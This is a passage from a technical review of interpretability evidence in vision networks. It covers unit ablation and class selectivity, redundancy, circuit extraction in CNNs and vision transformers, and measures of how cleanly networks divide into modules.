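A unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much harm removing it would do. In the digit network, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. In the ImageNet network, highly selective units were no more important than the rest. DeepMind (2018) told general readers that "cat neurons" may be easier to interpret but are not more important. Morcos and colleagues went further and suggested that methods that look for a selective unit's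 ideal input may be misleading.

However, class selectivity is a bad measure of whether a unit detects a part. Suppose a perfect eye detector averages 2 on each of 400 animal categories and 0 on the other 600. Then μ_max is 2, μ_rest is about 0.8, and its class selectivity is only 0.43. The score is low because eyes appear in many categories. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for features.

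### Damage to particular categories

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but also measured accuracy for each category. They used AlexNet and a small ResNet, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. One AlexNet unit responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall category by 50 points.

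For more than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points but lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

Both can be true because each category has the same number of test photographs, so the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the category drops. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and affects nothing else, overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy by half a point in every category looks more than three times as important, because overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. Across AlexNet's units, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a unit with higher class selectivity tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit category.

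The measurements largely agree, and the dispute is mostly about what "important" means. Overall accuracy is a sensible measure for an engineer who wants to shrink the network, but a poor one for deciding whether a bed detector is a working part, because a unit can matter for a few classes and still have little effect on overall accuracy.

However, the drop in the worst-hit category is partly due to chance, because it is the largest of 365 drops. Each Places category has 200 test photographs, so a 10-point drop means only 20 more photographs misclassified. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units, using the same kind of rotation as *Network Dissection*. Chance should affect both experiments about equally, but removing real units did more damage to the worst-hit category. The affected categories also made sense. For example, removing the waterfall unit made the network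 worse at recognizing fountains and hot springs too.

Knowing what a unit responds to is often not enough to predict which category its removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues used measures of units' responses to make this prediction for networks with 365 categories. In networks not used to fit the predictor, they were right about 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

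Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed small groups of units from VGG-16, another convolutional network trained on Places. For each category, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that category in training photographs, then measured the damage on separate photographs. For ski resorts, the top four units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

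| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) | Choosing among all 365 categories (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Top 4 for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| Top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |

The result was similar for the other categories. Removing each category's top 20 units reduced average accuracy at telling that category from the rest to 53.0%, barely above chance.

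Removing the units was bound to reduce the network's accuracy on ski resorts, because the researchers chose units whose removal had that effect. But the procedure didn't ensure that the top four units would detect things found at a ski resort, or that overall accuracy would hardly change. Those two findings are good evidence that the network uses the units roughly as their labels suggest.

Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many categories matched human concepts better than units important to one category or none. This is to be expected of modular components, since a feature such as snow helps to identify many kinds of scene. It is also a reason not to search for components by class selectivity. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units matter to most categories, some to particular ones, and some to none.

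### Training with selectivity pushed up or down

Ablation damages a network that trained with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training itself. They added a term to the training loss:

loss = classification error − α × (average class selectivity of the units)

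A negative α penalises class selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers trained 20 copies of each network at every setting. The main experiments used Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and photographs | Average class selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 51.57% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.22 | 53.60% |
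| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | About the same as ordinary training |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Pushed far up (α = 5) | About 25% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20 times | About 2 points lower |

Even small increases in selectivity lowered accuracy, while large reductions lowered it only slightly and sometimes raised it. The penalty could have moved selectivity from single units to mixtures of units instead of removing it, so the researchers searched for the most class-selective mixtures in each layer. These had also become less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where they hardly changed. Some category information in those layers may therefore have moved from single units to mixtures.

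These results make it hard to argue that a good classifier needs units devoted to single categories. They are much weaker evidence about whether it needs eye or wheel detectors, which serve many categories and so have lower class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study closer to the question of parts, in which Ukita found that removing units strongly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones.

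An ordinary network may depend on its selective units, so removing them could impair its performance, even if another network could be trained without such units.

The importance of class-selective units may also depend on the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* reports that these units appear in the first few passes through the training photographs and then become much less common. Removing them during that early phase does harm, and penalising selectivity during the same phase interferes with training. This is hard to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that penalising selectivity does little harm, unless the strength of the penalty or the choice of network explains the difference. If the early-training account is right, some selective units in a finished classifier are left over from that phase, and removing them should have little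 effect.

### The deleted head-and-neck unit

Counting mistakes by category is still too coarse for some units. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, but photographs of both belong to the same category. Suppose half the beagles in a test set face right, and removing a unit that detects right-facing heads lowers accuracy on those photographs by 20 points. Accuracy on all beagles would fall by 10 points, and that figure wouldn't show that only the right-facing ones were affected.

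Olah ran a test of this kind by deleting the right-facing head-and-neck unit, which led to errors on animals facing right. This tests a more specific prediction than the ski resort experiment, because the weights imply errors only on animals facing one way, while a unit that helped with dogs in general would cause errors whichever way they faced.

The evidence is a single line on a slide from a 2020 talk. It omits the number of photographs, the size of the drop and any figure for animals facing left. A control would be easy to run, since flipping each photograph produces the same animal facing the other way. The size of the drop matters because the more direct routes outside the two pathways might carry enough information to identify most right-facing dogs without the deleted unit.

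### When another unit carries the same information

Suppose a head detector takes input from two eye detectors, a and b, and outputs min(1, a + b). A ReLU network can compute this because min(1, s) = max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) when s ≥ 0. On a photograph of a face, both eye detectors output 1.

| Eye detectors removed | Calculation | Head detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, 1 + 1) | 1 |
| a | min(1, 0 + 1) | 1 |
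| b | min(1, 1 + 0) | 1 |
| a and b | min(1, 0 + 0) | 0 |

Removing either eye detector alone changes nothing, but removing both stops the head detector from responding. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the head detector does not depend on the eye detectors, even though they are its only inputs.

The effect of removing a unit also depends on the photographs used. If one eye is hidden and only unit a fires, removing a stops the head detector from firing. The same unit can therefore look useless on one set of photographs and essential on another.

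Single ablations can also overstate importance. If the head detector instead computes max(0, a + b − 1), it needs both eyes, and removing either eye detector takes its output from 1 to 0. Each eye detector then appears responsible for the whole output, so the effects of single ablations can't be added up as shares of the output.

Real classifiers show signs of redundancy. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that matched Morcos's results when it removed single units, but suggested that selective units do help when it removed larger and larger groups. Good classifiers may also be more redundant than bad ones. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new photographs withstood losing units better than the five that did worst.

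Training methods also affect how much a network depends on single units. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit did far less damage to the worst-hit category. Fewer units in that layer matched human concepts, and the layer before it became more sensitive to single removals. Some of the specialisation had moved to the earlier layer, so testing only the last layer could wrongly suggest that the network had lost its specialised units.

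The obvious remedy is to remove units together, but there are too many combinations to try them all. The 480 units of mixed3b make 114,960 pairs and more than 18 million groups of three. Zhou and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which removes the unit whose loss most reduces accuracy on a category, then repeats this step on the damaged network. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on a category by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

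Even a greedy search can miss backups. In the eye example, removing either detector alone does no damage, so the search may not select either one. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, which has the same weakness. Their 20 units for ski resorts probably leave out some that contribute but have a good substitute.

Redundancy can also be used too easily to explain away negative results. If removing a supposed eye detector has no effect, its defenders can always say that another unit took over. To support that claim, they need to identify the other unit, remove both, and show that this does more damage than removing two comparable units chosen at random.

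### Newer vision models

The four studies discussed here, from 2025 and 2026, remove or edit units in newer vision models. They add evidence about redundancy and selective groups of units, but none repeats the earlier tests of single units in an ordinary image classifier, so they don't settle that dispute.

*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tests models that describe pictures in words. One of them, InstructBLIP, has a vision encoder that processes the image and a smaller component, the Q-Former, that passes the result to a language model. A CLIP score measures how well the model's words match the picture. For dogs, lowering this score by about 30% required removing 20,000 of the encoder's 239,616 units (8.35%), but only 70 of the Q-Former's 9,216 units (0.76%). The encoder may hold many copies of the same information, or the method for choosing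 units may have missed the encoder's most important ones.

Two other studies found that removing groups of selective units caused selective damage. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a model whose units are laid out on a sheet, partly in imitation of the brain. Suppressing the 10% of vision units most selective for faces impaired face recognition in a way that suppressing regions selective for other categories did not. Pushing 15% of the face-selective units towards "face" made the model report faces in nearly every picture. These are strong results for groups of units, but the unusual layout may encourage specialised regions that ordinary classifiers lack. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing units sensitive to one culture mainly hurt answers to questions about that culture,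 while removing random units did little. The culture-sensitive units were in the part of the model that produces text.

Selective units mattered much less than other units in an experiment on radar images. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that fills in hidden parts of these images, which often contain a grainy noise called speckle. They ran the model on a noisy image and, rather than removing units, set chosen units to the values they would have had on the clean version. Restoring the clean values of 36 units that respond selectively to speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring those of 64 other units in the model's first block, chosen for their estimated effect on the reconstruction, recovered 44.1% of the quality lost to noise. Of that improvement, 96.5% remained when the speckle-selective units were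 held at their noisy values.

The researchers also tested whether any large change to the 64 units would have improved the reconstruction. They used activations from a different scene, scaled to affect the layer's output by the same amount. The reconstruction got worse, so the units carried information specific to the scene.

This result extends the doubts about selectivity from categories to features, which Morcos and colleagues did not test. But speckle is an unusual feature because it hides the scene the model must reconstruct. Even a perfect speckle detector would reveal little about the field underneath, whereas a snow detector helps a scene classifier recognise a ski resort.

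## Evidence from extracting the connections that serve one category or feature

Removing a unit shows what a network loses without it. In extraction experiments, researchers instead keep a small set of connections, delete the rest, and check whether a chosen unit still responds as before or the network still recognizes a chosen category. If so, the remaining connections form a circuit sufficient for that function. An algorithm can find such a circuit without anyone inspecting individual weights.

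Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, developed the method because the circuits that people had read by hand were incomplete. A diagram connecting InceptionV1's car unit to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies looks convincing, but it leaves out every other connection into the unit and doesn't show how well the unit would work without them. It also goes back only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network detects windows and wheels.

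### Scoring connections and removing them

A connection here is the small grid of weights between one unit and a unit in the next layer. Extraction usually runs as follows:

1. Choose a target, such as a unit in a middle layer or the output for one category.
2. Run a set of photographs through the network.
3. For every connection that leads to the target, multiply the activation it passes on by the target's gradient with respect to that activation.
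4. Set the lowest-scoring connections to zero and leave the others exactly as they were.
5. Compare the target's behaviour with its behaviour in the full network.
6. Remove more connections, and stop when the behaviour falls below a chosen threshold.

Hamblin and colleagues' score for a connection is

score = average over positions of |a × ∂f/∂a|

where a is the activation that the connection passes on and f is the target. They add the scores up over all the photographs. The product estimates how much the target would change if the connection disappeared. Suppose one connection passes on an activation of 4 and the target has a gradient of 0.5 with respect to it, so the score is 2. Another passes on 10, but with a gradient of 0.01, so its score is 0.1. The second connection carries more but matters less to this target.

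An estimate is necessary because there are too many circuits to test them all. One AlexNet unit has 12,864 connections leading to it, and there are about 4 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 13 of them. Step 4 also rules out retraining, because training could build a new circuit instead of revealing an existing one.

The estimate can fail when units carry the same information, as in the head detector that computes min(1, a + b) from two eye detectors. If each eye detector has an activation of 0.8, their sum is 1.6, so a slight change in either doesn't affect the output. Both gradients are zero, so both connections score zero and the procedure removes them early. Scoring again after each round of removals would fix this, because once one eye detector is removed, the other has a gradient of 1.

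Hamblin and colleagues tested three gradient-based scoring methods, one that rescores in this way and two simpler ones, on four ordinary networks and an AlexNet trained to have few large weights. They extracted circuits for 60 units in each network at 13 fixed sizes. The three methods worked about equally well, and all beat ranking connections by the size of their weights, which supports the earlier worry about reading only the largest weights.

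The measure of success was the correlation between a unit's original activations and those of its circuit on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. In the specially trained AlexNet, all 896 units of the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with half their connections. As more connections were removed, the correlation fell quickly for some units but stayed high for others, even with only 0.1% of their connections left.

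The correlations were calculated on the same 2,000 photographs that supplied the scores, so they could be somewhat too high. Correlation also ignores scale. If a unit's activations on four photographs are 8, 6, 2 and 0 and its circuit gives 4, 3, 1 and 0, the correlation is perfect. But a later unit that fires only when this input is at least 5 would fire on two of the photographs in the original network and on none of them with the circuit.

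### Circuits inside a single unit

Unit 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer has 12,864 connections. Hamblin and colleagues reduced its circuit to 13, few enough to draw the whole circuit back to the pixels, and the unit's activations still correlated highly with the originals. The circuit's strongest path detects a magenta dot to the right of the centre. The unit's ordinary feature visualisation looks much more complicated, so a person who relied on it would probably have misjudged what the unit detects.

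Researchers can also extract a circuit using only selected photographs. Unit 9 in the fifth layer of the specially trained AlexNet responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit using only the terriers and another using only the cylinders. As they removed connections, each circuit kept responding to the kind of image used to extract it for longer than to the other kind. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer connections but differed more in later layers. When they instead split the photographs into two random halves, the circuits overlapped heavily, and neither circuit kept its response to one half after losing its response to the other.

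They took this as evidence that the unit combines two distinct features, since a single feature common to terriers and cylinders should have produced a single circuit. The same experiment on InceptionV1's unit 4e:55 would help test Cammarata's suggestion that cats and cars both excite it because they share a V-shaped outline.

However, another of their experiments weakens the inference. Unit 53 in AlexNet's fourth layer seems to detect concentric circles, which most people would call one feature. Hamblin and colleagues drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles and extracted a circuit for one arc that excited the unit strongly. This circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. A circuit extracted for a different angle shared less than 10% of its connections with the first. So a unit with one meaning can also be driven by nearly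 separate circuits, and the network might likewise use different connections for a V made of fur and a V made of metal. Separate circuits show that the network computes two responses differently, but people still have to decide whether the responses belong to one feature.

### A circuit for each of 1,000 categories

Researchers at Harvard applied the method to AlexNet's 1,000 category outputs and described the results in two short abstracts in 2025, but the figures look contradictory.

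Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, give the fuller account of the procedure. They score the connections for a category and remove the lowest-scoring ones. Then they take the category's score from the pruned network, leave the other 999 scores as they were in the full network, and see which category wins. Their measure is circuit substitution accuracy, or CSA:

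CSA = (share of the category's photographs that the network gets right) − (share of other photographs that it wrongly puts in the category)

They chose the size of each circuit using 20 photographs per category and tested it on 30 new ones. Because pruning can raise or lower all of a circuit's scores, they also adjusted the output's bias to maximize CSA.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) uses the same measure. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) revises the method.

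| Abstract | Connections kept | Performance | Overlap between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle | Median of 5.0% | 85% of the full network's CSA | From under 1% to over 99% |
| Andrade and Konkle | About half (average "sparsity" of 45.3%) | Average CSA of 47.5%, against 52.3% for the full network | Most pairs highly similar, some highly separate |
| Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez | 6% | 2% more accurate than the full network | Declines from layer to layer |

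The circuits keep either 45.3% or 54.7% of the connections, depending on what Andrade and Konkle mean by "sparsity", which they don't define. In the paper they build on, by Hamblin and colleagues, it means the share of connections kept. But Andrade and Konkle write of "increasing" sparsity as they prune, which suggests they mean the share removed. Either way, these circuits are around ten times the size of the 5.0% circuits.

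Some of the gap comes from the stopping point, since circuits needed 5.0% to reach 85% of the original CSA, while Andrade and Konkle's circuits retained 90.9% on average. A median also gives less weight than an average to a few very large circuits. But neither difference seems large enough to explain the whole gap. The standard deviation in Andrade and Konkle's results was 16.2 points, so a 5% circuit would have been unusual there.

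The order of pruning may matter more. Andrade and Konkle pruned the fully connected layers near the output until CSA fell below the threshold, before pruning the convolutional layers. By then, the circuit had little accuracy left to lose. A method that compares connections across all layers could distribute the loss better. The 2026 revision uses such a method, and its circuits are again small. The 5.0% and 45.3% figures come from different procedures, so averaging them would be meaningless.

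The 2025 abstract with the smaller circuits also reports that CSA often rose as pruning began. It peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's value, with a median of 13.3% of connections left. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest that the full network uses inhibition to manage competing pathways, and that pruning removes this inhibition from the target.

The way connections are scored could produce much of this rise. Hamblin and colleagues ignored the sign of each product, but Andrade and Konkle don't describe doing this. If the scores keep their signs, connections that inhibit the target score lowest and are pruned first, which raises the network's score for the category on photographs of all kinds.

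CSA penalises false alarms only lightly. With 20 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, there are 20 photographs of the target category and 19,980 others. If the full network gets 10 of the 20 right and wrongly assigns 10 others to the category, its CSA is about 50%. A circuit that gets 18 right but makes 400 false alarms scores 90% − 2%, or 88%. The circuit scores far higher, although 400 of the 418 photographs it assigns to the category don't belong there.

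The revised method prunes excitatory and inhibitory connections separately to keep them in balance. Its circuits were only 2% more accurate than the full network, which fits the idea that much of the earlier gain in accuracy came from lost inhibition. The circuits were still small with the revised method, so their size is a more trustworthy finding than their gain in accuracy.

### How much two circuits share

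The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is the same intersection over union used in *Network Dissection*, applied to connections. The score depends heavily on circuit size. Two circuits that each keep a share p of the connections at random have a similarity of about p / (2 − p), which is 0.33 when each keeps half the network and 0.03 when each keeps 5%. Some similarity between Andrade and Konkle's large circuits is therefore inevitable.

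Layers also differ greatly, which a single figure for the whole network does not show. In the 2026 study, circuits kept an average of 93% of the weights in layer 1. Two circuits of that size have a similarity of at least 0.86, because each is missing only 7% of the layer. Layer 1 hardly affects the overall figure of 6% of weights kept, because almost all of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights are in the fully connected layers.

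In layer 6, the first fully connected layer, circuits kept an average of 5.2% of the connections, so the average connection appears in 52 of the 1,000 circuits. But the median connection appears in only 3, so a minority must appear in a great many. In the later fully connected layers, many connections appear almost only in circuits for living things or almost only in circuits for nonliving things.

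These results fit a network whose categories share early processing and gradually separate. They are some of the best evidence for specialised connections in an ordinary classifier, but the circuits don't divide the network into 1,000 modules. A category's circuit includes nearly all of layer 1, so removing the whole circuit would disable the other 999 categories as well.

### Circuits in vision transformers

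In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from two vision transformers, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other an open version of CLIP. The connections, or edges, in these circuits link larger components, which are processing blocks and attention heads (the separate attention operations within a layer). Each edge is the contribution one component makes to another's input.

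Their method measures the effect of each edge instead of estimating it from a gradient. They paired each photograph with a copy in which software had removed the object and filled in the background. They then went through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal from the original photograph with its signal from the copy. If the category's score hardly changed, they left the replacement in place. The edges that still carried signals from the original at the end formed the circuit.

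In the label-trained network, circuits with under 10% of the edges kept nearly all the accuracy on their category. The simplest gradient-based method did little better than removing edges at random, and a more careful version needed about ten times as many edges. Activation times gradient evidently works much better in AlexNet than in this network.

Related categories had more similar circuits. The circuits for two corgi breeds shared many more edges with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which was most similar to those for other guns. But when Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for telling two categories apart, most of the edges in them belonged to both categories' circuits. The network seems to distinguish the categories largely through shared edges that carry different information for each.

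Żukowska and colleagues also used circuits to reduce an error in CLIP. Large text on a photograph can easily make the model name the written object instead of the one shown. The researchers extracted circuits for this error and suppressed the text-related signal on the circuits' edges. The success rate of attacks using such text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same to random edges reduced the success rate much less, which is good evidence that these circuits carry the effect of the text.

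### Different photographs, different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the extraction 20 times for each category, using a different sample of 128 photographs each time. Circuits for the same category had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of the same size shared 75% to 89% of their edges. This agreement is substantial, since circuits with a tenth of the edges would have a similarity of only about 0.05 by chance. Still, only 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a category, apparently counting only edges that some run had selected. A diagram from any one run would include many edges that another run would leave out.

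Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. In the head detector, when both eye detectors, a and b, are at 1, a procedure that tests a first will remove it, because b is sufficient on its own, and will then have to keep b. If it tests b first, it will remove b and keep a. Both of the resulting circuits are sufficient, but their similarity is 0.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on language models, defines this situation formally. A circuit is ε-faithful if its performance on a task is within ε of the full model's. If two different circuits are both ε-faithful, the model has no single circuit for the task. The paper calls such circuits non-unique, and strongly non-unique if they also have little overlap.

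But some of the disagreement in the vision transformers looks like sampling error. Żukowska and colleagues tried samples of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 photographs, and the circuits became more alike with each increase. Redundancy alone wouldn't cause that. Stronger evidence of redundancy would be two circuits that still differ with much larger samples and that both work on the same new photographs.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the unstable parts. They start with 50 photographs of a category and delete each with probability 0.6, leaving about 20. They extract a circuit from the remainder, repeat this 1,000 times, and keep only the units that are reliably present in more than 95% of the circuits. A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that these choices would stay the same after up to r changes to the photographs:

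r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log(p)⌋

τ is the required level of agreement, p is the probability of deletion, and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping a single photograph. Covering five changes at the same τ would require deleting about 89% of the photographs each time, leaving five or six out of 50.

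A guarantee about one photograph in 50 is modest, but the procedure may have wider benefits. When Anani and colleagues extracted circuits again from several collections of unusual images, the certified circuits generally changed less than ordinary ones.

### Circuits that outperform the network

Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are more accurate than the networks they come from. The figures below are for ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50, and cover 100 categories, except on OOD-CV, where they cover 6.

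| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit | Units kept, ordinary and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70.0% and 33.6% |
| ImageNet-A (hard natural photographs) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40.0% and 34.2% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40.0% and 26.9% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70.0% and 41.6% |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 categories) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70.0% and 41.7% |

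Each circuit was tested only on images assigned to its own category, so the rise in accuracy on hard photographs from 7% to 94% after deleting two-thirds of the network's units may not show better recognition. A crocodile circuit is tested only on crocodile photographs, so it would score 100% if it answered "crocodile" to every image. The ImageNet-O result in the last row makes this a serious concern. Those images show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 categories, so no answer can be correct in the ordinary sense, yet the circuits gave the answer counted as correct 98% of the time.

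The test also has smaller problems. Its ImageNet photographs are the ones Anani and colleagues used to find the circuits, and for each collection they report the circuit size that scored best. Testing each circuit on photographs from other categories would show whether it can still recognise a crocodile or just answers "crocodile" more often, whatever the photograph shows.

Even if the gains in accuracy are real, a more accurate circuit may not be a better explanation of the full network. For digital watches, certification kept units that respond to dials and dropped units that respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues call the dropped cues spurious, and a classifier might well be better without them. But if the full network recognises watches partly from wrists, an explanation that omits them is less faithful to it.

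Faithfulness should mean that a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Common measures capture this only in part.

| Measure | Used by | Change that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the original activations | Hamblin and colleagues | All activations shrink or shift together |
| Circuit substitution accuracy | Andrade and Konkle | The circuit makes many more false alarms |
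| Accuracy on the category's own photographs | Żukowska and colleagues, Anani and colleagues | The circuit gives its category's name to almost anything |

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, scores circuits on the same kind of scale as the study that rebuilt vision transformers from features, with the full model at 1. A circuit that outperforms the model scores above 1, so the mismatch is visible. But the score is an average over inputs, so a circuit that outperforms the model on some inputs and underperforms it on others can still score near 1.

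### Circuits for parts of a picture

A whole category is a coarse target. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from a single photograph and look for several circuits, each for a different thing in it. They pick out units that respond to the photograph more strongly than to 99% of others. From each of these, they work forward through the network and add a unit in the next layer if it passes two tests. Setting the earlier unit to zero must lower the later unit's activation considerably, and the two units must share enough of the photographs that excite them most:

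shared photographs = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁|

where S₁ and S₂ are the top photographs for the earlier and later unit. The required share is the average over all units in the later layer. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including ones for sky, flags and a clock.

Kwon and colleagues then removed the circuits' units from the network and measured the drop in its output score on 100 photographs. In ResNet-50, the score fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of units at random lowered it only to 15.66, and removing units from outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. The network therefore depends on the chosen units. However, the method starts from units that respond strongly to the photograph, while many randomly chosen units would already be close to zero, so setting them to zero changes little. Removing equally active units from outside the circuits would be a fairer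 comparison.

The requirement for shared photographs excludes connections between units that seem unrelated, which makes the circuits easier to read. But a part and a whole can have different top photographs. A window detector may respond most strongly to houses, and a car detector to cars, even if the car detector depends on the window detector. The method would tend to drop that connection, although the circuits of 2020 were meant to explain how windows and wheels are combined into a car. The method is better suited to following one theme through the layers, such as the blue of a peacock, than to showing how parts make up an object.

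In one study, 33 participants rated the circuits' relevance to the photograph at 3.65 out of 5, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. The method selects connections partly for their shared photographs, so we would expect good readability ratings. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

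### Size and readability

A small percentage of a large network can still be far too many connections to inspect by hand. Five percent of AlexNet's connections is about 3 million weights. Someone who checked one weight per second without a break would need five weeks to check the weights for a single category.

The vision transformer circuits have far fewer parts. A network with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer has roughly 2,000 edges under Żukowska and colleagues' definition, so a circuit that keeps a tenth of them has about 200. But each edge carries hundreds of numbers for every patch of the image. The circuit shows which components exchange information about corgis but not what that information is, and the components may still be just as hard to understand.

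A circuit simplified enough to read may leave out connections that matter. Circuits extracted from language models trained to have mostly zero weights can be that small, but they "may be interpretable yet unfaithful", according to the title of a post on the forum LessWrong. AlexNet's magenta-dot detector, which keeps 13 of 12,864 connections, is the most readable circuit here and leaves out the most. Its high correlation on ordinary photographs is good evidence that it captures the unit's main function, but the omitted connections could still matter for photographs unlike those in the sample.

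## Evidence from dividing whole networks into groups of units

Extraction starts from a target a researcher has picked, such as one unit or one category. Researchers can also start without a target and check whether the units of a whole network fall into groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. They call this pattern of connections structural modularity. Functional modularity means that each group performs its own function, and a network can have one kind of modularity without the other.

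### Measuring how cleanly a network divides

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat a network as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Each point is a unit, and each line joins two units in neighbouring layers. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight between the two units. Where a grid of weights joins them, as in a convolutional network, the strength is the sum of the absolute values in the grid.

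The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how good a division into groups is:

n-cut = Σ over groups of (weight leaving the group / total weight attached to the group)

A group's total weight counts each edge inside the group twice, once for each end. Suppose two triangles, whose edges all have weight 1, are joined by a single edge of weight 0.2. Each triangle has a total weight of 6 + 0.2 = 6.2, of which 0.2 leaves it, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.2/6.2, or about 0.06. If the joining edge has weight 3 instead, the n-cut is 2 × 3/9, or about 0.67. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves it, which is 3% for the weak joining edge and 33% for the strong one.

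A large network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of line strengths and D the diagonal table of each unit's total line strength. The method takes the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, which give each unit k coordinates. Strongly connected units get similar coordinates, and a standard algorithm then sorts units with nearby coordinates into k groups.

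Almost any graph with both strong and weak lines has some division that looks fairly good. As a control, the researchers therefore shuffle the weights at random within each layer, divide the shuffled network in the same way, and compare its n-cut with the original network's.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of this work, covers small networks in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers trained the networks in the ordinary way, then gradually removed 90% of the weights. Networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an average n-cut of 2.000 for four groups, compared with 2.042 for their shuffled copies. Seven of the ten networks divided more cleanly than all 320 of their copies. All ten networks trained on small pictures of clothing did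 too, but only one of the ten trained on a shrunken grey version of CIFAR-10 did. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks divided less cleanly than every copy.

An n-cut of 2.000 for four groups means that, on average, half of the weight attached to a group connects it to other groups. The paper describes its networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right.

Filan and colleagues later tested six ready-made ImageNet classifiers, with twelve groups each. The shares below are their n-cuts divided by twelve.

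| Network | Weight leaving a group, trained | Weight leaving a group, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

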